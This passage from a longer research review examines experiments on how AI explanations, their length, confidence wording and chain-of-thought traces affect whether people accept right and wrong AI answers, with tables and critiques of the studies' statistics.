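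This experiment also helps to separate the effect of argument from that of new information. The explanations in the examples mostly reused facts already in the table, such as the student's absences and study time, yet people followed the AI more when it used these facts to argue for its prediction.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and made decisions worse when it was wrong. At that rate, explanations would reduce overall accuracy only if they reduced it by more than 17 points when the AI was wrong.

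### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people are not doomed to be misled by explanations. They proposed that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking the AI against those of simply going along with it. In a simplified form, it is worth checking when:

q × d × B > k

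Here q is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, and d is the chance that checking would reveal the error and lead to the right answer. B is how much better it is to be right than wrong, and k is how burdensome the effort of checking is.

Suppose someone earns 25 cents for a right answer, thinks the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong and would correct 90% of its errors by checking. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 25, or 4.5 cents. If the person wouldn't make the effort for less than 6 cents, they will accept the AI's answer without checking. If an explanation makes checking easy enough that they would do it for 3 cents, they will check.

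But the same explanation can also change q. If it persuades the person that the chance of error is only 10%, checking is worth 2.25 cents, less than the 3 cents it costs. The person then goes back to accepting the answer unchecked, even though the explanation made checking easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze experiments with 731 people, in which a simulated AI suggested exits. In hard mazes, where tracing a route unaided took a lot of work, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the AI's route was highlighted than when they saw only its answer. Explanations that took more effort to use were less helpful, and higher pay for right answers reduced overreliance. These results are the best evidence that the effort of checking matters, because the researchers varied the effort and the pay while keeping the task the same.

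However, mazes are an unusually favourable case. If the suggested exit is wrong, no unbroken route leads to it, so the highlighted path has to cross a wall. The explanation therefore cannot convince a reader who follows the path to the end. A paragraph about the population of Brazil, by contrast, can be fluent and consistent and still contain a false number.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) centres its theory on this difference. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that showing how the AI reasoned is not enough. In their view, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify for most tasks. For those tasks, d in the formula above is close to zero, and making the explanation quicker to read does not help.

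The theory could become circular if people called an answer "verifiable" whenever an explanation helped. A fair test would measure verifiability separately. For example, researchers could give one group the explanations, plenty of time and good pay for checking answers, then use its success rate to predict how a second group behaves under ordinary conditions. The maze experiments come close to such a test, because anyone can see in advance that a drawn route is easier to check than an unsupported answer.

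### The "Persuasion Paradox" experiments

Some recent experiments got opposite results on two kinds of reasoning problem. In an abstract posted in 2026, Cohen, Feng and Bloch described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without consistently making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a revised account of the experiments, drops the phrase and softens some of the claims.

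The visual problems were RAVEN matrices, in which a person picks the shape that completes a grid. In the main comparison, 100 students, 20 per condition, each solved ten puzzles. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Students who saw a language model's explanation accepted 84.2% of the right answers but corrected 16.2% of the wrong ones. Students who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each option accepted 75.8% of the right answers and corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones.

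According to the earlier abstract, explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors in these puzzles, but in the revised paper the differences in error correction between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055). The answers also came from different models in different conditions, so the wrong answers may not have been equally tempting. The figures suggest, but do not show, that the explanations caused the low rate of correction.

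The other problems were LSAT questions, which 80 students answered with help from ChatGPT-5.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

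The model's explanations helped students both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Few of the other experiments found that explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These students were also the only group to exceed the AI's accuracy of 60%.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit LSAT questions better than visual puzzles. An LSAT question contains all the text a student needs, so the student can compare the explanation with the passage line by line. For a visual puzzle, the student first has to translate the explanation into shapes and positions. Fok and Weld's theory would predict the same difference, since an explanation makes a wrong answer easier to check on the LSAT than on a visual puzzle.

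The LSAT result is based on a small sample. With 20 students and four wrong answers each, the difference is between 22 corrections out of 80 and 38 out of 80. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, which are different measures, so one may be a copying mistake. "Corrected" means that the student chose the right option, so a student who rejected the AI's answer but picked another wrong one would not count. The figures therefore don't directly measure how often students accepted the AI's wrong answers.

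### Two results that look like exceptions

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the price in an advert was reasonable. An AI that was right 75% of the time gave its verdict with or without an explanation. Explanations significantly raised acceptance of right verdicts, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong verdicts without explanations and 37.7% with them, but this difference was not significant.

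Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding from this that explanations help people accept right answers without making them accept more wrong ones. They found no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong verdicts. The improvement in overall accuracy does not establish that conclusion either, because the AI was usually right, so accepting its verdicts more often could raise accuracy even if people also accepted more wrong ones.

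Another part of the experiment shows that people can treat an uninformative cue as evidence. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one based on the car's specifications. This made them accept more right verdicts but override fewer wrong ones (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The effect came from adverts where the two verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the adverts so that the AI was no more accurate when the two agreed.

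In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's fact-checks, choosing either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. They could click to open the two documents behind each fact-check. The group that saw explanations of the verdict used wrong predictions 39.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the group that saw explanations of why the AI was more or less certain, and 35.5% for the group that saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the AI's certainty. The type of explanation had no significant effect.

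These figures are low partly because participants who were unsure could ask for more research, whereas those in most other experiments had to commit to an answer. The documents probably helped keep the figures low too, since nearly everyone opened at least one. But 83% of people without explanations opened all of them, compared with 57% of those who saw explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who saw explanations of its certainty. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading that would have let people check the AI.

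These two experiments look much less exceptional when compared with the one by Kim and colleagues. The table shows acceptance without and with an explanation, and sensitivity (d′) calculated from the percentages.

| Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no links | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% | −0.33 → −0.17 |
| Kim and colleagues, with links | 73.4% → 79.9% | 68.2% → 76.9% | 0.15 → 0.10 |
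| Mishra and colleagues | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 0.27 → 0.35 |
| Warren and colleagues, explanation of verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% | 0.98 → 0.98 |

Acceptance of wrong answers rose in every row. Treating responses as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about −4 to +8 points for the used cars and −4 to +12 for the fact-checks. Both intervals include the 4.6-point increase that Kim and colleagues found for answers without links. So although only some of the experiments reached statistical significance, their estimates of the effect's size do not clearly differ. A rough average of the four rows, weighted by precision, is an increase of about 5 points.

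Adding an explanation mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's answer. It hardly changed their sensitivity, which is how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity differed a great deal between experiments, and it depended far more on the questions and the available evidence than on whether there was an explanation.

Explanations of uncertainty may be more of an exception. People who saw them used 32.1% of wrong predictions, slightly fewer than people without an explanation, but they also used slightly fewer right ones (71.4% against 72.8%). Neither difference is large enough to show that such explanations reduce overreliance. Still, a text listing reasons to doubt the verdict would plausibly persuade people less than one giving reasons for it.

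### What could separate helpful explanations from harmful ones

Explanations most clearly helped people catch errors in the maze and LSAT experiments, where they could check the explanation against the maze or question in front of them. People judging incomes, startup ideas or trivia could not do this, and explanations mostly made them agree with the AI more. This pattern supports the verifiability theory, but only the maze experiments directly varied how easy the explanation was to check. The other experiments also differ in their models, participants and questions.

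The fact-checking experiment is harder for the theory to explain. Participants had documents to check the explanations against, but the explanations did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Perhaps the explanations made participants less inclined to read the documents. In the cost-benefit model, this would mean that the explanations reduced the doubt that makes checking worthwhile.

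Task difficulty divides the results less clearly. The trivia questions, visual puzzles and LSAT questions were all chosen to be hard. Difficulty can make people depend more on the AI, but it also lets a useful explanation save more effort, as it did in the hard mazes. In one of the visual-puzzle experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that when a student's first answer differed from the AI's, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. Explanations may therefore influence people most on questions where they start with no view of their own.

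Better incentives might also make people check more. Kim, Marusich, Mishra, Warren and their respective colleagues all paid participants a fixed amount, so catching a mistake earned them nothing extra. The LSAT students received 10 shekels for every right answer. But the students solving visual puzzles were paid on the same terms, and explanations did not make them more accurate. This fits the formula, which multiplies the reward by the chance that checking works, so a larger reward does little if people cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

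The evidence is more limited for people who give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Danry's participants rated each headline before seeing the AI's verdict, and explanations still moved them further towards the wrong view. In the visual-puzzle experiment that collected first answers, 27 students answered on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. When their first answer differed from a wrong AI answer, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. Across all puzzles, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

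The explanation made these students more confident but did not change how many of the AI's mistakes they corrected. However, they had already answered each puzzle twice before they saw the explanation, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds again. Chatbots, by contrast, usually present the answer and the explanation together. None of these experiments randomly assigned only some people to give a first answer, so they cannot show whether giving one protects against a persuasive explanation.

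Adding an explanation adds both words and arguments, so only experiments that vary the explanation's length, such as the one by Steyvers and colleagues, can show whether longer explanations persuade more. Marusich and colleagues compared three styles of explanation with fairly similar average lengths, so their results are evidence about style, not length. The most extravagant style did not increase reliance the most.

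## Experiments that vary the length of the explanation

Few experiments have compared longer and shorter explanations of the same AI answers, and their results seem to conflict. Longer explanations have made people more confident, but people have agreed with an AI about equally often whether they saw one reason or three. In a small experiment, people caught the most errors in responses of medium length. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things and compared different lengths. Lengthening an explanation also tends to change its content, so it is hard to attribute any of these results to length alone.

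### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of explanation length with 179 people in the United States. Each person read an AI's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Two groups saw GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and another group saw GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. The models answered 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

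After the model chose its answer, the researchers produced nine versions of the reply, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure"). They set no length limit for the long versions and told the model to use as few words as possible for the short ones. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the level of certainty. Each participant saw a question only once. Across participants, every question appeared about equally often in each version, so an easy question could not make one length look better than another.

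Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. Bayes factors don't measure the size of an effect.

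The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies (0.5 is guessing). The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did. Both scores are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 that other participants achieved with the models' default explanations, probably because the certainty expressed in the replies was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so "I am sure" often accompanied a wrong answer.

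This experiment measured confidence, which is not the same as accepting wrong answers. Someone who accepts any answer they think is more likely right than wrong will accept it at either 70% or 78% confidence. Longer explanations could therefore raise average confidence substantially while changing few decisions.

The content of the explanations changed along with their length. In a published example, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the correct answer is that the two carts then have the same velocity. The long, confident explanation uses the conservation of momentum and rules out two other options because the carts have different masses. The short, confident one includes the false claim that velocity "is conserved in collisions". The short, unsure one ends by giving a different option as correct.

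Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. The AUC results fit this, since careful readers might have used the extra detail to spot errors. But a careful reader who knows no physics could find the longer explanation of the carts more convincing because it is better argued. A model can also write a fuller argument for a wrong answer, so such a reader would become more confident without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

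### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

As a remedy, Steyvers and colleagues propose changing the wording of an explanation but not its length. Users normally do not see the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer, but these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the participants did. The researchers therefore suggest using "not sure" when the model's probability is low, "somewhat sure" when it is moderate and "sure" when it is high. For GPT-3.5, they set the boundaries at 65% and 75%.

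They reused the judgments from the length experiment, keeping only those in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. They did not give these matched explanations to a new group.

| Model | Calibration error, default → matched | AUC, default → matched | AUC of the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 → 0.15 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.29 → 0.23 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.75 |
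| GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.78 |

The researchers chose the boundaries that worked best on the same data they used to measure the improvement, which makes it look somewhat larger than it would be with new participants. But the improvement remained when they averaged over all the boundaries they tried for GPT-3.5, with an AUC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20. They also found similar improvements with 81 more people, who read the default explanations rewritten to sound either more or less certain.

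In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), 68 people checked factual claims, and cues about certainty also increased their trust. This sensitivity to wording could mislead people if a model sounds sure when it is wrong, so the remedy depends on the model's probabilities being informative.

Participants who saw the multiple-choice questions also picked an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they picked the AI's. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Keeping only the explanations with matched wording did not raise participants' accuracy.

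This is less surprising given that a reader can doubt the AI's answer and still have good reason to pick it. Suppose a reader correctly believes that the answer has a 40% chance of being right and has no idea which of the other three options is best. Each of those has a 20% chance on average, so the reader should pick the AI's answer. Doubt is useful when a person can act on it, for example by looking the answer up or asking an expert, but in this task the only alternative was to pick another option.

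### One reason or three

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, measured how often people agreed with an AI after seeing no reasoning, one reason or three. They assigned each of 752 people to one of these conditions. Acting as hiring managers, the participants each judged 40 invented candidates with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model.

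For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two scores, each from 1 to 5, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which represented what a manager learns by meeting a candidate. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. To determine who should be hired, the researchers used a formula that gave personality fit the most weight (1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education). They set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the extra score and less accurate than people with it.

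Participants had ten past hiring decisions to learn from. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every right decision but did not find out which ones were right.

| | No reasoning | One reason | Three reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement without the personality score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
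| Gain in accuracy from having the score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When participants had the personality score, showing one reason raised agreement by 4 points, and showing two more raised it by another 0.4. If we treat the decisions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the second increase is about −1.1 to 1.9 points, so the extra reasons had at most about half the effect of the first. The results without the score are less clear, because the increases were only 1.3 and 0.7 points. People already agreed with the AI almost 90% of the time, which left little room for any explanation to raise agreement.

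The personality score made people rely less on the AI, as it should have, but the effect was smaller when they saw reasoning. Agreement with the AI fell by 11.5 points among people who saw no reasoning, 8.7 points among those who saw one reason, and 9.0 points among those who saw three. People who saw reasoning also gained less accuracy from the score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led participants to make less use of information that they had and the AI lacked.

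The smaller gains somewhat overstate this loss, because reasoning also made people slightly more accurate with the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good idea. They therefore had less room to improve. The gain was 1.2 points smaller with three reasons than with one, but that difference is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the longer text did more harm.

Chen and colleagues did not report agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations, so their experiment does not show how often participants accepted wrong ones. Some of the extra agreement was probably with wrong recommendations, since accuracy rose less than agreement did.

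The longer text in this experiment contained more arguments, not a longer chain of steps. Chen and colleagues found Gemini's full reasoning "excessively long", so they had a model condense it into three reasons for the decision. They also told the model to write as if it were still working the problem out. In their published example, the text with one reason has 61 words and the text with three has 177. Both give reasons only for the recommendation, so they resemble one-sided summaries more than reasoning traces.

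In that example, the AI advises against hiring someone with low education and average experience. Its first reason is that the company had rejected a better-educated candidate with the same experience. The other two reasons describe patterns in the same ten past decisions, which the participants had also seen. The extra reasons added little evidence, so a sensible reader might have given them little weight. In the persuasion experiments where more arguments had more effect, the additional arguments usually raised new points.

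Participants also may not have read the longer text. It appeared at 20 words per second, so all 177 words were on screen in about nine seconds, but most people would need around 45 seconds to read them. Across 40 candidates, that comes to about 7,000 words. But people can see that a text is long without reading it, so if length alone were a strong cue, three paragraphs should still have been more persuasive than one.

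### The experiment that favoured a middle length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether people accept wrong answers. They gave 24 professionals 15 responses from GPT-5 to questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking. One question asks whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. Eight responses were right. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. Participants judged whether each response was correct.

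The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them by length into three groups. The table shows the acceptance rates their statistical model estimated and the sensitivity (d′) calculated from those rates.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 75.5% | 45.8% | 69.3% |
| 95% interval for wrong answers | 58–87% | 29–64% | 51–83% |
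| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.12 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

People therefore caught about 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. At face value, medium-length responses made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues did not find such an improvement at any length.

But the seven wrong answers were spread over three groups, an average of two or three per group. Each question came with a response of only one length, so a group's rate depends heavily on which questions it contained. If the medium group contained two wrong answers, and participants caught one 80% of the time and the other 28%, the average would be 54% whatever the effect of length.

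Friedman and colleagues used a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. They argue that this keeps differences in difficulty from being mistaken for effects of length, but it cannot do so reliably here, because that would require the same question to appear with responses of different lengths. The model as they describe it also does not account for some participants being more trusting than others.

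Even if we accept the model, the results are uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives p = .02 for medium versus short responses and p = .07 for medium versus long ones. Long and short responses did not clearly differ. This evidence is too weak to support the researchers' advice that designers should limit the length of AI output.

The errors were also unusual because the researchers changed only the conclusion, so a wrong response contradicted its own reasoning. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When a model makes a mistake of its own, the explanation often supports the wrong answer, so readers may have no mismatch to notice. The experiment is better evidence about how well people spot contradictions than about how well they resist a convincing case for a wrong answer.

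### What changes along with length

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, to make them longer without adding information. They repeated each review's summary, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out answers the reviewer had already given as multiple-choice ratings. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

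The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, and the originals scored 3.73. A random rating of a padded review had a 64% chance of being higher than a random rating of its original, counting ties as half. On a five-point scale, padding added 0.83 points to ratings of how fully a review covered the required aspects, but only 0.31 points to ratings of how well supported it was.

This is the best evidence that length can impress people, even experts, when the content stays the same. But the experts rated the quality of human writing, not whether an answer was true. A longer review can reasonably look more thorough, and repeating a rating in words might make it a little more useful. Goldberg and colleagues also told participants they were in a study, and nothing depended on the scores, so participants may have read less carefully than they would for a real decision.

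Most comparisons do not separate length from content this well. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that the models' messages were much longer than the human ones, but they also had more complex sentences, harder vocabulary and more elaborate explanations. Any of these could explain why the models were more persuasive. Limiting the length does not solve this, because a model that has to be brief must leave something out. Marusich and colleagues cite research by Pauli and colleagues in which asking a model for a different persuasive style also changed the length of its text considerably, and they note that limiting length in the prompt can make the text less persuasive.

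In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), conversations with more messages were slightly less likely to end with the participant persuaded (p = .049). People who disagree with an assistant have more reason to keep arguing, so their disagreement may have made the conversations longer. The result therefore does not show that talking longer makes people less likely to be persuaded.

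Shortening an explanation can help for reasons unrelated to the number of words. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments with full explanations, partial ones or none. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. They contain less than full ones, but the researchers also designed them to make people think for themselves by leaving them some of the work. A short explanation that leaves nothing to work out might not have the same effect.

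A short explanation can also be hard to check, so word count does not measure the work of checking it. Stanford HAI reports that written directions in the maze experiments did not reduce overreliance at any difficulty, because checking them was as much work as solving the maze.

A word count also does not show how many steps an explanation has. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes experiments in which people applied lists of rules that varied in several kinds of complexity. Adding lines or introducing new concepts slowed people down much more than repeating the same terms. People also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones that each defined a concept for the next. Breaking an argument into small steps may therefore make it more tiring to follow, even if each step is easy. But these results are about speed and preference,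 so they do not show whether people accept more wrong answers when an explanation has more steps.

Steyvers et al., Chen et al. and Friedman et al. did not vary the number of steps separately from the number of words. To do that, an experimenter could write a two-step and a nine-step argument for the same answer, each in 150 words, and compare how often people accept them. Without such a comparison, we do not know how the number of steps affects acceptance of wrong answers, even if longer explanations do persuade more.

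### Why the results differ

Two experiments by Maehigashi and Yamada, reported in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, help to reconcile the results. They asked people in Japan to choose a route with the help of an AI. In the first experiment, explanations of 100 and 300 Japanese characters both increased trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, but the two lengths did not differ significantly. In the second, explanations of 300 and 1,000 characters increased acceptance compared with 50. The choice of route was a matter of preference, so the experiments could not compare acceptance of right and wrong advice.

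The table leaves out the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, who did not assign lengths at random. The English equivalents of the Japanese texts are very rough.

| Experiment | Lengths compared | Measure | Effect of more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 24–34 and 64–115 words | Confidence | Higher |
| Maehigashi and Yamada | 50 and 300 characters (about 20 and 130 words) | Acceptance | Higher |
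| Maehigashi and Yamada | 100 and 300 characters (about 45 and 130 words) | Acceptance | No significant difference |
| Chen and colleagues | About 60 and 180 words | Agreement | No significant difference |
| Goldberg and colleagues | 268 and 755 words | Rated quality | Higher |

For people judging AI advice, the increases appear when the shorter text is very short. A text of 20 or 30 words has room for little more than one claim, but 60 words can hold a complete argument, and further text seems to add less. If so, Steyvers and colleagues found an effect of length because their short explanations were often too brief to make a complete argument, while the shorter text in the hiring experiment already made one.

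This account is tentative because the experiments differ in other ways. Confidence ratings on a percentage scale can show small changes that a yes-or-no decision misses. Participants in the hiring experiment had also committed to an answer and had past cases to reason from, while most people answering the exam questions knew little about the subject. People with no other basis for judging an answer may rely more on how thorough its explanation looks.

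The peer reviews do not fit the pattern, since ratings rose even though the originals were already 268 words long. This may be because people were asked to rate quality, and they have a reason to reward length when covering more points is part of what makes a review good. An answer is no more likely to be true because its explanation covers more points. If this explanation is right, length should influence people more when they rate the quality of a response than when they decide whether it is correct.

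### Whether longer answers are more often right

Relying on length would do less harm if longer answers were usually right. In the main experiments, length could not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers lengthened the explanations for both. The evidence is mixed on whether longer answers are usually right in ordinary use.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that false answers from language models tended to be longer than true ones, and that length alone often detected errors as well as more sophisticated methods did. Two proposed reasons are that a model may elaborate to keep a false answer coherent and that an early mistake may lead to further mistakes. People who trust longer answers would therefore tend to trust false ones. But another language model judged which answers were false, and if it was biased toward marking long answers wrong, the pattern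 would look stronger than it is.

Comparing models gives the opposite result. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on long legal research tasks, models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7). The researchers think this is mainly because more capable models happened to write more. GPT-5.5 was an exception: it had the second-highest score, but its answers were among the shortest, averaging about 990 words.

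These findings are compatible. Better models may write more on average, while each model writes more when it is wrong. For someone who uses only one chatbot, a longer answer could therefore be a warning sign.

### Tested lengths and real output

The explanations in these experiments were short by current standards. The longest ones that Steyvers and colleagues tested had a median of 115 words, while average answers in *Legal Research Bench* ranged from about 350 words for GPT-5.4-mini to about 2,320 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Legal research calls for longer answers than trivia does, but experts' answers to the legal questions averaged only 536 words.

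Much of the extra length in the models' answers came from section headings, background and detailed discussion of undisputed points. This makes the answers more like the padded peer reviews than the three-reason explanations in the hiring experiment, so the hiring experiment is not good evidence that such padding has no effect.

Reasoning traces can be even longer, with thousands of words for a hard mathematics problem. If persuasion levels off after a short paragraph, a trace may be no more persuasive than a brief explanation. But few people will read thousands of words closely, and those who skim may take the length as a sign that the model worked hard. Traces also often contain false starts and doubts, which could make readers more cautious. The explanations in the hiring experiment had none of these, because the researchers had asked only for reasons that supported the decision.

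## Experiments with chain-of-thought output from reasoning models

Few experiments have shown people real reasoning traces, so there is little direct evidence on whether longer traces are more persuasive or whether expressions of doubt in a trace make readers less likely to accept its answer. Most users of commercial products never see a full trace.

### What current products show

Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the traces. According to *Thinking*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the full trace of a Claude model. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text by default. Some of them may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer if asked. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking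 across model versions*, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, while Claude 4 models returned summaries.

OpenAI's guide to reasoning models recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work and describes its reasoning as internal. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, expose the full chain of thought, but the models it hosts do not. A reply in the forum thread *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?* quotes OpenAI documentation stating that the hosted models provide summaries of their reasoning only if the developer opts in.

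Developers then decide what to show their own users. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Too Much?* that ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down panel that users can open. Users of commercial chatbots will therefore usually see a summary of the reasoning or none of it, and the experiments with full traces apply mainly to open models such as DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss.

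### Full traces on hard science problems

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned people to five groups of 25. Everyone judged AI answers, half of them wrong, to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The table shows how often each group accepted the answers and the sensitivity (d′) calculated from those rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
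|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The paper's abstract calls traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" and concludes that they make people accept more of both right and wrong answers. The table does not support that conclusion for traces. People who saw the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation increased acceptance of both, and acceptance of wrong answers rose by just 3.8 points.

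Palod and colleagues also conclude that only arguments on both sides made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although sensitivity was slightly higher with the full trace. The trace summary also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did with the bare answer, although they say only arguments on both sides did this.

These differences are uncertain, because each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments and the researchers report no significance tests. If we treat the judgments as independent, the 95% confidence interval for a trace's effect on acceptance is about +2 to +28 points for right answers and −14 to +14 points for wrong ones. The trace probably made people accept more right answers, but it could have raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, roughly the average in the experiments that added an ordinary explanation,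 or lowered it by as much. The increase in sensitivity could easily be due to chance (p is about .1).

### Why "false trust" was highest without an explanation

In their introduction, Palod and colleagues write that traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust". Their own figures show a decrease. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so when half the AI's answers are wrong:

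false trust = F / (H + F)

False trust is wrong-answer acceptance divided by the sum of right-answer and wrong-answer acceptance. It was 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%, with no explanation and 54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0), or 41.9%, with the full trace. It fell because people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers, while wrong-answer acceptance was about the same in both groups.

The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but it raised acceptance of right answers by more, so false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9%. False trust was lowest, at 40.9%, when people saw arguments on both sides.

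Palod and colleagues suggest that false trust was high without an explanation because people lacked the knowledge to judge a bare answer. This makes sense because people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will accept both equally often, and half of what they accept will be wrong. False trust is a useful measure for deciding how far to rely on an answer that someone has already accepted.

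### Readers who found the trace helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached that answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the full traces and 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, even though the model that wrote those explanations had not seen the original reasoning.

The published percentages for full traces are detailed enough to recover the counts behind them.

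| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

The average of 54% for wrong answers combines two different reactions. People accepted nearly every answer when they found the trace helpful, but otherwise rejected most of the wrong answers and about half of the right ones. A trace may persuade some readers and raise doubts in others, leaving the average close to what it would be with no trace.

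However, people rated the trace after judging the answer. Accepting an answer may have made them more likely to rate its trace as helpful, so the ratings do not show that helpful-looking traces caused people to accept wrong answers.

The effect of a trace may also depend on what the reader already knows. Among people who said they might solve a problem given more time, 47.4% of judgments were correct when they saw only the answer and 61.7% when they also saw the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80.0% and 63.6%. This drop weakly suggests that a trace can distract people who would do well without it, but the 63.6% could represent as few as 7 correct judgments out of 11.

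### Arguments on both sides

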